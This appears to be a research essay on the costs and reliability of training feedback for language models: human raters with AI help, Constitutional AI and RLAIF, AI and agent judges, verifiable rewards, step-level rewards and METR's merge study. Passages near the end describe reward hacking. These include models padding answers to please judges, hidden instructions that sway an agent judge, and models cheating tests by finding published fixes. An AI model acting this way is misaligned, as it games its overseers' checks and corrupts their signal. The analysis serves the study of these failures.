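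AI help can also narrow a rater's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Those given a ChatGPT review kept 89 percent of the issues it raised and looked mostly at the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems than developers without help, but did not find more of the serious ones.

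The risk seems to vary with the person and the task. In *Bias in the Loop*, people with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Professional translators did better in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024). A model marked possible errors in German translations before the translators judged them. The researchers garbled some of the text and left the garbled part unmarked. Translators with AI help marked it 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those without. The model had been set to mark too much rather than too little, so the translators using it may have learned to check everything. However, they were less likely than unaided translators to give the garbled version a lower overall score.

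*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that people under time pressure tend to approve a model's verdicts without properly checking them. It proposes having people set the criteria and the model apply them.

### Better judgments and cheaper ones

Most of these experiments show that help can improve judgments, but far fewer show that it makes them faster. The clearest time saving was on a short, routine task in *AnnoABSA* (2026), where eight people labelled the opinions expressed in short texts and AI suggestions cut their time by 30 percent.

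| Task | Time without help | Time with help | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling opinions in a short text (*AnnoABSA*) | 34.8 seconds | 24.2 seconds | Not compared here |
| Judging a translated segment (Zouhar and colleagues) | 58 seconds | 52 seconds | More than three times as many errors marked |
| Finding flaws in a summary, early experiment (Saunders and colleagues) | 6.27 minutes | 6.26 minutes | 77% more flaws reported |
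| Answering a hard mathematics question with the model's answers and critiques (Wen, Lou and colleagues) | 23.2 minutes | 21.3 minutes | 44% → 70% correct |

The savings from AI help depend heavily on whether time is measured per error found or per output reviewed. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, the time per reported flaw fell from 8.5 minutes to 4.8, but the time per summary did not change. Translators' time per marked error fell by more than half, from 71 to 31 seconds, but their time per segment fell by only 10 percent. A developer who wants a list of errors therefore gets many more for the same money, but one who needs a verdict on each output saves little or nothing.

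A better AI critic won't necessarily save raters time. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review that correctly listed every planted problem and told them a model had written it. These developers took as long as those who had no help, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The experiment's 72 reviews took about 42 minutes on average, for programs of at most 528 lines.

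Comparisons are a partial exception. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques made comparisons faster. They then tested whether critiques brought one person's verdict closer to the combined verdict of five people working without help. Critiques written by people clearly did, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test on finding flaws, adding supporting quotations to the model's critiques saved almost a minute, and just highlighting the words that a critique shared with the text saved nearly as much.

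More accurate judgments can still save money if a developer then needs fewer of them. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 69.3 to 73.3 percent, which by the earlier formula raises the information in each judgment from 0.11 to 0.16 bits. If the judgments took no longer, a developer would need about a third fewer for the same information. The true saving is probably smaller, because raters who see the same quotations may make the same mistakes. In training, these shared mistakes could do enough harm to outweigh the saving. McAleese and colleagues point out that critics may introduce consistent new biases, and they did not test whether a model trained on assisted judgments turns out better.

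Jain and colleagues saved far more time by accepting the fact-checker's verdict whenever its confidence was fairly high and sending people only the other 280 sentences. At the speeds they report, one person would need about 76 hours to judge all 1,918 sentences, but only about 19 hours to judge those 280 with quotations to help. Combining the fact-checker's verdicts with majority votes from assisted raters gave 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent for the fact-checker alone. Some of the gain may come from practice, since many of these raters had done the task before. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates the result a little.

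Zouhar and colleagues found a similar saving. Skipping the segments in which the model marked no errors would cut the budget by up to 24 percent and hardly change the ranking of translation systems. In both cases, most of the saving comes from accepting a model's assessment without human review.

### Work whose quality lies in the whole

Fact-checking is easy to split because a sentence is usually true or false regardless of the rest of the document. Stories are harder to split. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details, scattered across a book, that imply growing love or resentment. Each is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they form one of the book's main themes. Similarly, a clue in a mystery may look irrelevant until the last chapter.

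The same thing can happen in professional work. Suppose one section of a business plan assumes that prices will rise by 2 percent a year and another assumes 6 percent. Each section may be sound on its own, so a rater who sees only one has no reason to object. Software has similar faults, but McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT mostly on short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread over many lines or programs with several files.

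A developer could add a step that looks for conflicts between parts, but would have to know what kinds of conflict to look for. It would be easy to extract every assumption about prices and compare them, but much harder to list in advance everything that might make an argument fail. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to divide a task instead of following a fixed rule, which might help if it learned to check for connections between the parts. They leave open which tasks can be divided at all.

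Some qualities of a report can't be judged by rating its parts separately. A rater has to read most of the report to judge whether it answers the client's question, gives the important points enough space and reaches a conclusion that its evidence supports. Summaries can speed this up, but a fluent summary may hide a gap in the argument that the rater needs to notice.

For work of this kind, AI help is more promising than splitting the task, but there is little evidence on long outputs. The labelers in Saunders et al. judged summaries of at most a paragraph, and the crowdworkers in Jain et al. judged single sentences. If AI help cut the time needed to judge GDPval's deliverables by 10 percent, as it did for translated segments, an expert would still need 98 minutes for each judgment.

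## Replacing human comparisons with AI feedback

An expert who needs 98 minutes with AI help still costs far more than a model judging alone. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons, and the rest of the training can stay the same. The price of a judgment then depends on computing costs instead of wages.

### Constitutional AI

The first to train a model this way were Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted Anthropic's assistant to avoid harmful answers without paying people to label them. In place of labels, they wrote 16 short principles for each stage of training and a few worked examples. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Training goes like this:

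1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model receives a randomly chosen principle, criticises its own answer and rewrites it. It does this four times, with a newly drawn principle each time.
3. The researchers train a second model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
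4. This second model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, together with a random principle, and chooses between them as in a multiple-choice test. The probabilities it gives the two options become the label, so a close call might count as 60–40.
5. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

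The critiques in step 2 were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful anyway.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons. Having people make them would have cost about $183,000 at $1 each, the price in the earlier chat example. People still made the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, which were 43 percent of the total.

Bai and colleagues hoped that AI supervision would be more efficient than human feedback, but cost was only part of their motive. They expected models to outperform people at more tasks and wanted methods that could still supervise those models. They also wanted an assistant that explained its refusals, because their earlier one often dodged sensitive questions. A short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, and a developer who changes the objective can rewrite the principles without collecting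 new human labels.

Crowdworkers in the study had originally chosen whichever answer was more harmless, which often rewarded evasion. For the final tests, the researchers told them to prefer answers that explained the problem over equally harmless answers that dodged it. Crowdworkers judged the constitutional model less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, but part of its lead probably comes from this change, because the model trained on human labels had learned from choices made under the old instructions. The result is therefore better evidence that AI labels are easy to update than that they are more accurate than human labels.

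Anthropic still uses a constitution in training, though a very different one. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) explains that the current version replaces a list of standalone principles with reasons why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. For example, Claude should put safety first when its aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. An explanation can guide behaviour in cases that no rule mentions, which probably matters more as tasks get longer and more varied.

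### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small versions of PaLM 2 on comparisons made either by people or by the largest version. People then judged the results.

| What people judged | Trained on human feedback | Trained on AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
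| Helpful answers, preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people compared a model trained on AI feedback with one trained on human feedback, they preferred the first 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful answers. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

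The AI labeler agreed with people on 78 percent of the summary comparisons. The researchers compared this with an agreement rate of 73 to 77 percent between people, but the comparison favors the model because they tested it only on pairs for which the human rater had been highly confident. The labeler's best agreement with people was 69 percent on helpfulness and 72 percent on harmlessness.

A much less accurate labeler produced a model that was nearly as good. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 63 percent of the summary comparisons. By the earlier formula, that is about 0.05 bits per label, compared with 0.24 bits at 78 percent agreement. People still preferred summaries from a model trained on these labels over the starting model's summaries 68 percent of the time, not significantly below the 71 percent for the better labeler. So cheap, noisy labels can work if there are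 enough of them, at least for short texts.

Because AI feedback is cheap, it can also be collected throughout training, which helps avoid the problem of the Pong agent, whose behaviour changed until the comparisons collected at the start no longer covered it. In another version of the experiment, the AI labeler scored every new answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained with a reward model 60 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest this is partly because the scores always applied to the model's current behaviour.

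All of this work concerned chat answers and summaries of Reddit posts, which people can judge fairly cheaply. Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

### What an AI judgment costs now

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback began with pairwise preferences and later spread to testing and to rewards based on written criteria. AI can now judge long reports cheaply against such criteria. For DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each report against about 306 criteria, at an average cost of $0.27 per report, or less than a tenth of a cent per criterion.

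A person who took one minute per criterion would need about five hours. At the $14 an hour that Chen and colleagues' clinical raters earned, the work would cost about $71, or 260 times as much as using the model. At $90 an hour plus a 50 percent vendor markup, it would cost about $690, or 2,500 times as much.

Judging can still be a large part of the total cost. Huang and colleagues spent $1,069 on generating 2,304 reports and $629 on judging them. The cheapest model in the test wrote a report for about one cent, so judging its work cost 22 times as much as producing it. At that rate, judging a million reports during training would cost about $273,000. Judges also cost more when they have more to read, which is why judging a PaperBench attempt costs $66.

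### Do AI judges hold up on long, expert work?

Chen and colleagues compared seven models' verdicts with people's on their six sets of long outputs. They ran one model both with and without extended reasoning, and they gave some judges written criteria, a reference such as a correct answer or an expert's report, or both. Accuracy averaged 56 percent and reached 67 percent with the best combination, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two options.

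Accuracy varied greatly with the task. These figures are averages across the judges:

| Question for the judge | No help | With written criteria | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer of a long analysis correct? | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| Which of two research reports is better? | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Which of two pieces of creative writing is better? | 58% | 58% | Not tested |
| Which of two clinical reviews has more insight? | 52% | 48% | 50% |

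Experts agreed with each other 68 percent of the time on the 200 research reports, so judges with written criteria did about as well on them as a second expert. On clinical reviews, these judges did no better than chance. Disagreement between the human raters may explain some of that. Chen and colleagues also counted refusals and inputs too long for the model as errors, which lowers some of the figures.

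When the researchers swapped the order of the two clinical reviews, the judges picked a different review on 21 to 56 percent of pairs, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was the least consistent, and its overall accuracy was 41 percent. On pairs where its choice changed, it was right in exactly one of the two orders, or half the time. On the pairs where its choice stayed the same, it must therefore have agreed with people only about 30 percent of the time, or on roughly 12 pairs out of 40. Chance may have played a part, since there were so few pairs and GPT-5.2 was the worst of the judges. But the result suggests that the model consistently favoured something the human raters did not value.

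Newer models may be better judges, but general ability was a poor predictor of judging ability here. GPT-5.2 scored lower on average than several models that are weaker at other tasks.

Experts can improve an AI judge by making their standards explicit. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tried this on AI answers about the news. In interviews, they asked senior experts how they assess such answers, and they turned the interviews into rules. Two other experts labelled examples using the rules, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels, then tested it on new examples.

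| Question | Agreement between experts (Krippendorff's α) | Judge against the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source does the answer cite? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way does the answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. F1 isn't corrected for chance, so the higher numbers on the right don't show that the judge beat the experts, though the judge clearly learned to apply the rules.

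Two coding agents built their own judges without the experts' rules, and those judges were much worse at spotting bad sources. They scored 0.03 and 0.30 on a similar scale corrected for chance, compared with 0.79 for the expert-guided judge. The agents had only a minimal task description and no expert labels, so this mostly shows that a judge needs to be given the standard to apply.

The expert-guided judge agreed with experts much less on whole answers than on single sources. Its correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.76 for the quality of sources, but 0.37 for the overall sourcing of an answer. Goldfarb and colleagues work at Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind. They have tested the judge only on news so far.

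### Judges that run checks

An agent judge can run a program to see whether it works, or open a cited web page to see whether it supports a claim. A judge that only reads the output can't check either. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, January 2026) presents agent judges as a remedy for the biases and unverified verdicts of ordinary judges.

In their November version, You et al. compare agent judges directly with ordinary ones and, as a result, reach the more cautious conclusion that agent judges have no uniform advantage. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the best agent judge scored 66.7 percent and the best ordinary judge 67.7 percent. The other four agent judges scored between 45 and 52 percent. On another test, RM-Bench, the best agent judge scored 83.7 percent and the best ordinary judge 73.9 percent, but the other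 four agent judges again scored lower than all three ordinary judges.

These tests provide little information about long professional work, because most of the judges used small models and the tests don't measure how well a judge looks for evidence. The case for running checks is stronger for code, such as the replications in PaperBench.

Checks add cost, delay and new ways to fail. You et al. warn that an agent judge can check the wrong claim, misread a tool's result or, if several judges discuss a case, agree on a wrong verdict. A judge that opens files and web pages may also come across hidden instructions meant to change its verdict. This is especially dangerous in training, where the model being judged can earn a higher reward by influencing the judge.

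### Errors that training can exploit

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model prefers it. The harm from any difference between the two depends on what kind of answers the model favours more than people do.

AI judges often overrate long answers. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on that uncertainty. Qwen3-Max, which had the best result in the benchmark, gave the answer 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A model trained on this judge's scores could earn high marks by adding background material.

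Judges may also favour answers that resemble their own, as GDPval's automated grader seems to. A related bias can arise when a model writes the grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and criteria for DRBench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 came first. When Huang and colleagues had a model from another company, Kimi K2.6, rebuild part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 still led, but its advantage over Grok 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.34 standard deviations. This test had only ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

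AI judges make some mistakes because they share gaps in knowledge with the models they judge. Another user asked about Streamable HTTP, a way for programs to exchange data, and the answer mostly described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max also confused the two and gave the answer 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

A judge's average agreement with people can hide all of these problems. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's answers contain a kind of padding that experts dislike but that always gets the judge's top score. On a random test set, this lowers the judge's agreement with experts by at most 2 points. Now suppose the developer generates 64 answers to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 64 is padded is

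1 − 0.98^64

or 73 percent, so nearly three-quarters of the selected answers will have the flaw. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect.

When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Rewording some principles seemed to help, as did using many instead of one. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it became so confident that the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent to keep the trained model from giving extreme answers.

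### The human work that remains

People still have to write the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc for research, and thought a larger group should develop the principles for real use. Goldfarb and colleagues spent several hundred hours interviewing experts across several fields. They also needed two experts to label about 380 sources and 260 answers to adjust and test their judges of source quality and neutrality. A new field needs new experts and rules, but this work doesn't grow with the number of outputs the judge scores.

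People also have to audit the judge by judging a random sample of outputs themselves. If the judge agrees with them at a rate a, and the developer wants to know that rate to within a margin E with 95 percent confidence, the sample needs about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / E²

judgments. The table assumes 80 percent agreement and uses the 109 minutes and $245 per judgment of the earlier GDPval example.

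| Margin of error | Judgments needed | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 113 | $15,000 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 447 | $60,000 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 1,241 | $167,000 |
| ±1 point | 6,147 | 11,167 | $1.5 million |

An audit with a margin of error of 5 points takes less than 1 percent as many judgments as InstructGPT's training set, which had 33,000. But it gives only one average for all kinds of work. The same precision for each of GDPval's 44 occupations would take 10,824 judgments and cost about $2.7 million. The developer also has to repeat the audit after training, because the model's outputs have changed and may contain more of whatever the judge gets wrong. Including extra outputs with very high scores makes sense, since training is most likely to have exploited the judge's errors there.

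The formula requires independent judgments. Huang and colleagues checked their judge on 3,695 verdicts, but these came from only 12 reports. If the judge misreads one report, it may get dozens of related criteria wrong, so the verdicts provide less evidence than 3,695 independent ones would.

Experts' errors add to the uncertainty. If experts are right 82 percent of the time, as estimated earlier from GDPval, even a perfect judge would agree with a single expert only that often. A judge that agreed 66 percent of the time would be right in about 75 percent of cases, assuming its errors are independent of the experts'. Estimating that 75 percent to within 5 points would take about 820 judgments.

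Auditing for rare but serious errors also takes large samples. If an audit of n outputs finds none, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 judgments with no serious errors, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

A developer can save some of this work by choosing the sample more carefully. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models as stand-ins for people. It draws 20 random samples and measures how closely the judge's scores agree with the other models' scores in each one. People then label only the sample where this agreement is closest to the agreement on the whole dataset. On average, this took 32.5 percent fewer human labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. In a medical example with 5-minute labels at $500 an hour, 25 labels were enough instead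 of 50, which saved $1,042.

Unell and colleagues tested samples of at most 50 labels, and their method's advantage shrank as the samples grew. The method beat random sampling in only 54 percent of individual trials. It also offers no special help in finding mistakes that all the models share, because those mistakes don't cause disagreement between models.

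## Rewarding outcomes that a program can check

For some tasks, a short program can check whether the result is right, so a developer needs neither a person nor an AI judge. The program might compare the last number in a solution with the known answer, or run new code against a set of tests. This kind of training signal is usually called a verifiable reward. Most verifiable rewards are also outcome-only, meaning they depend on the final result and not on the steps that led to it.

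### How the training works

The best-known early case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on questions with checkable answers. Training for this first version, R1-Zero, went like this:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the same question, each with its reasoning and a final answer in a fixed place.
2. A program gives each attempt a score r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A second score rewards the correct layout.)
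3. The training algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group: A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It then makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no attempt differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

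Useful tasks are therefore ones that the model sometimes solves. Barber and Denain collected views for Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and environment companies. Several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of attempts. At 2 percent, a group of 16 attempts has a 28 percent chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 has a 73 percent chance.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It learned to write longer reasoning and recheck its work, although nobody had shown it examples. It made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. The computing cost about $202,000, or less than 4 cents per attempt. Paying people to judge every attempt would have cost $5.3 million at $1 each, as in the earlier chat example, or $1.3 billion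 at $245 each, as in the expert example.

The realistic alternative to checking answers with a program was a reward model, since nobody would have paid people to judge every answer. DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using a reward model on reasoning tasks. Reward models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek does not list the price of human labels as a reason.

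DeepSeek still needed reward models for writing and general chat in the finished R1. It trained one on 66,000 comparisons made by another of its models. It used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming.

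*Tulu 3* (2024), published two months before R1, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" but used the method only as a last step after other training. Half of its 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit. In the smaller of two models, accuracy rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on harder problems. The larger model hardly changed. Adding a reward model's scores to the program's made the results noisier. Models that moved further from their starting point tended to have lower average scores across all the tests, so training on one skill with a reliable check can still make a model worse at others.

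### What a check costs

A check can be expensive to build but is usually cheap to run. If it costs F to build and c to run, and the developer uses it n times, the cost per judgment is

F/n + c

For mathematics problems, F can be close to zero because teachers and competition organisers have already written the answers. For contest programming, DeepSeek had the problems but not the official tests, so it used a model to write test cases for 7,655 problems. It then removed the tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught incorrect ones.

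Office work is more expensive to check because the model needs an RL environment to do it in. This is a simulated workplace or program, such as a copy of a spreadsheet application, where each task has an instruction and a grader. People Barber and Denain interviewed around the start of 2026 said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

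The environment can be a separate expense. SemiAnalysis puts a copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. With 300 tasks per environment, these prices add between $67 and $1,000 to the cost of each task.

How often a developer uses a task matters as much as its price. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts per training run and five runs, or 320 uses. They cite R1 for the 64, but DeepSeek reports 16 attempts per question, which would make 80 uses. This table leaves out the environment and the running cost c:

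| Price of the task | Cost per judgment, 80 uses | Cost per judgment, 320 uses | Uses needed to beat a $245 expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2.50 | $0.63 | 1 |
| $2,000 | $25 | $6.25 | 9 |
| $20,000 | $250 | $62.50 | 82 |

A task that costs $2,000 to build with an automatic check would have to be used more than 2,000 times before it cost less per use than a $1 human comparison of chat responses. Building a check therefore saves the most where human judgment is expensive.

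A pass or fail can carry less information than an expert's comparison. If only 2 percent of attempts pass, even a perfect check provides about 0.14 bits per attempt, less than the 0.33 bits estimated earlier for one of GDPval's experts. But at $6.25 per check, the information costs about $44 per bit, compared with about $745 per bit from the expert.

Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should spend more on each task, because a poor task wastes the computing power used to train on it. They estimate that each attempt at a task will soon use 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, a run of 64 attempts would cost $480, and five runs would cost $2,400. With 16 attempts per run, five runs would cost only $600. They also have a financial interest in this conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks. Still, when training on a task costs hundreds of dollars or more, saving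 $100 on the task makes little sense if it makes the task worse.

A task's price also puts a rough upper limit on the expert hours spent on it. At $134 an hour, the earlier estimate for hiring a $90-an-hour expert through a vendor, $200 to $2,000 buys 1.5 to 15 hours. The real number is probably lower, because the price also covers engineering and the seller's profit. Some of those hours go to quality control. For example, if a model never solves a task, a second expert may have to solve it without seeing the answer to show that it is solvable.

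One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. This fits the earlier evidence on pay, which showed little sign that professionals in general are scarce.

Benchmark tasks can contain errors even after careful human review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a model's code change works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers helped select the tasks and three reviewed each one, so there were at least 1,500 reviews. Epoch AI still estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks had errors, and now labels the benchmark "flawed".

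Companies that used to sell mainly human labels now sell environments too. In November 2026, Foody confirmed that Mercor had acquired Deeptune earlier in the year, but did not give a price. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which agents can practise. Unlike an hour of an expert's time, a recreated application can be sold again unless the first buyer has exclusive rights. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Much of that money would still pay for human work, but the experts would build tasks instead of judging outputs.

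### Rewarding each step instead

A reward based only on the outcome gives full marks to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The alternative is to reward the steps, but then human labels become expensive again because someone has to judge every step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on grade-school math. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

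| Training method | How the model's final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

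Outcome-only training produced nearly as many right answers but far more faulty reasoning. In one solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. The estimates of faulty reasoning are noisy. The 12.4 percent figure would be 2.1 percent if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8 percent if one rater was enough.

The step-based reward model needed 9,856 human labels on 1,560 solutions. A reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right did almost as well when paired with imitation, with 4.4 percent faulty reasoning. It agreed with people's step labels 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier than working out the answer. They warn that the
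 result may not hold in other fields. Bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user, for example, can raise the user's satisfaction score.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage, on harder problems, for judging each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. They collected about 800,000 usable human labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions. At a guess of 20 seconds per label, the labeling took over 4,400 hours. Outcome labels needed no human labelers because a program could compare each final answer with the known one.

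Lightman and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of many solutions. On 234 questions from recent exams, the step-based model chose a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-based one. The two models had different training data, but step-based models also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds were trained on the same solutions, with labels from a large reward model instead of people. The researchers did not use either kind of reward to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result doesn't show which works better in reinforcement learning.

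To get more from each label, they also mostly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, since each was certain to contain a mistake the model had missed. In the smaller experiment, selecting solutions in a similar way made the labeled data about 2.6 times as efficient.

DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but gave up, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to score the steps also encourages reward hacking, and that model needs retraining.

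Researchers have since found ways to label steps without people. One is to let a model finish the task many times from a given step and count how often it succeeds. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this method, and people who checked 450 of the step labels corrected 46, or about 10 percent. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model labels the steps of a search for information, and people who checked 50 runs agreed with 84 percent of its labels. A stronger model that also checked the labels agreed well on final answers but hardly better than chance on whether a piece of reasoning had added anything useful. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a learned judge to check each step against rules about what it should produce. Automatic labels remove most of the cost of labeling, but they are least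 reliable for the intermediate reasoning that an outcome-only reward also misses.

### Code that passes the tests and still isn't good enough

In March 2026, METR measured how far test results differ from human verdicts on code. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected.

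The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and would have merged only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34 percent would score 50 percent. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

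The two gaps together imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks but produced a change that maintainers would merge on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. So maintainers would have merged roughly 40 percent of the AI changes that passed, compared with 68 percent of the human changes.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for instance because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't solve the problem. More of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only about quality. GPT-5 had more quality problems than the Anthropic models.

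The 68 percent baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could be from about 54 to 80 percent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the baseline too high. The maintainers worked without the automatic tests and style checks they normally use. The problems were old, and METR studied only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old, so current models may do better.

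The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually revises after getting comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It estimated that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence because the difference mostly disappears when the analysis includes only the best models available at their release.

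METR had studied the same question earlier with 18 harder tasks, whose human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study. In the earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed code from a single model and knew that a model had written it. The March study is more reliable, but its small fixes are less like the long tasks that make human review expensive. Larger changes have more places for faults that no test covers, so the gap may well be wider for them.

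A model trained only to pass these tests would get full marks even for code that breaks something else or that nobody wants to maintain. METR's study doesn't show that such training makes code worse, since it only compared finished models.

### How a model learns to cheat a check

Finding the published solution on the web, or searching a project's history for the later change that fixed the bug, is a clearer case of reward hacking than writing bad code that passes the tests, which may be an honest attempt. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

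Measured rates of cheating can be low. In PaperBench, for example, Starace and colleagues disqualified 1.5 percent of runs. But a small rate in testing can matter a great deal in training, because each attempt is scored relative to its group's average. If 15 of 16 attempts fail and one passes by cheating, the cheating attempt gets +3.87, the same score an honest solution would have received.

Rewarded cheating is worst on hard tasks. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 1 percent of its attempts. If it solves the task honestly in another 30 percent, about 3 percent of the rewarded attempts are cheats, but if it solves only 2 percent honestly, a third are. Each round of training then makes cheating more common. As developers move to longer and harder tasks, they need checks with fewer loopholes to keep cheats from making up more of the rewarded attempts.

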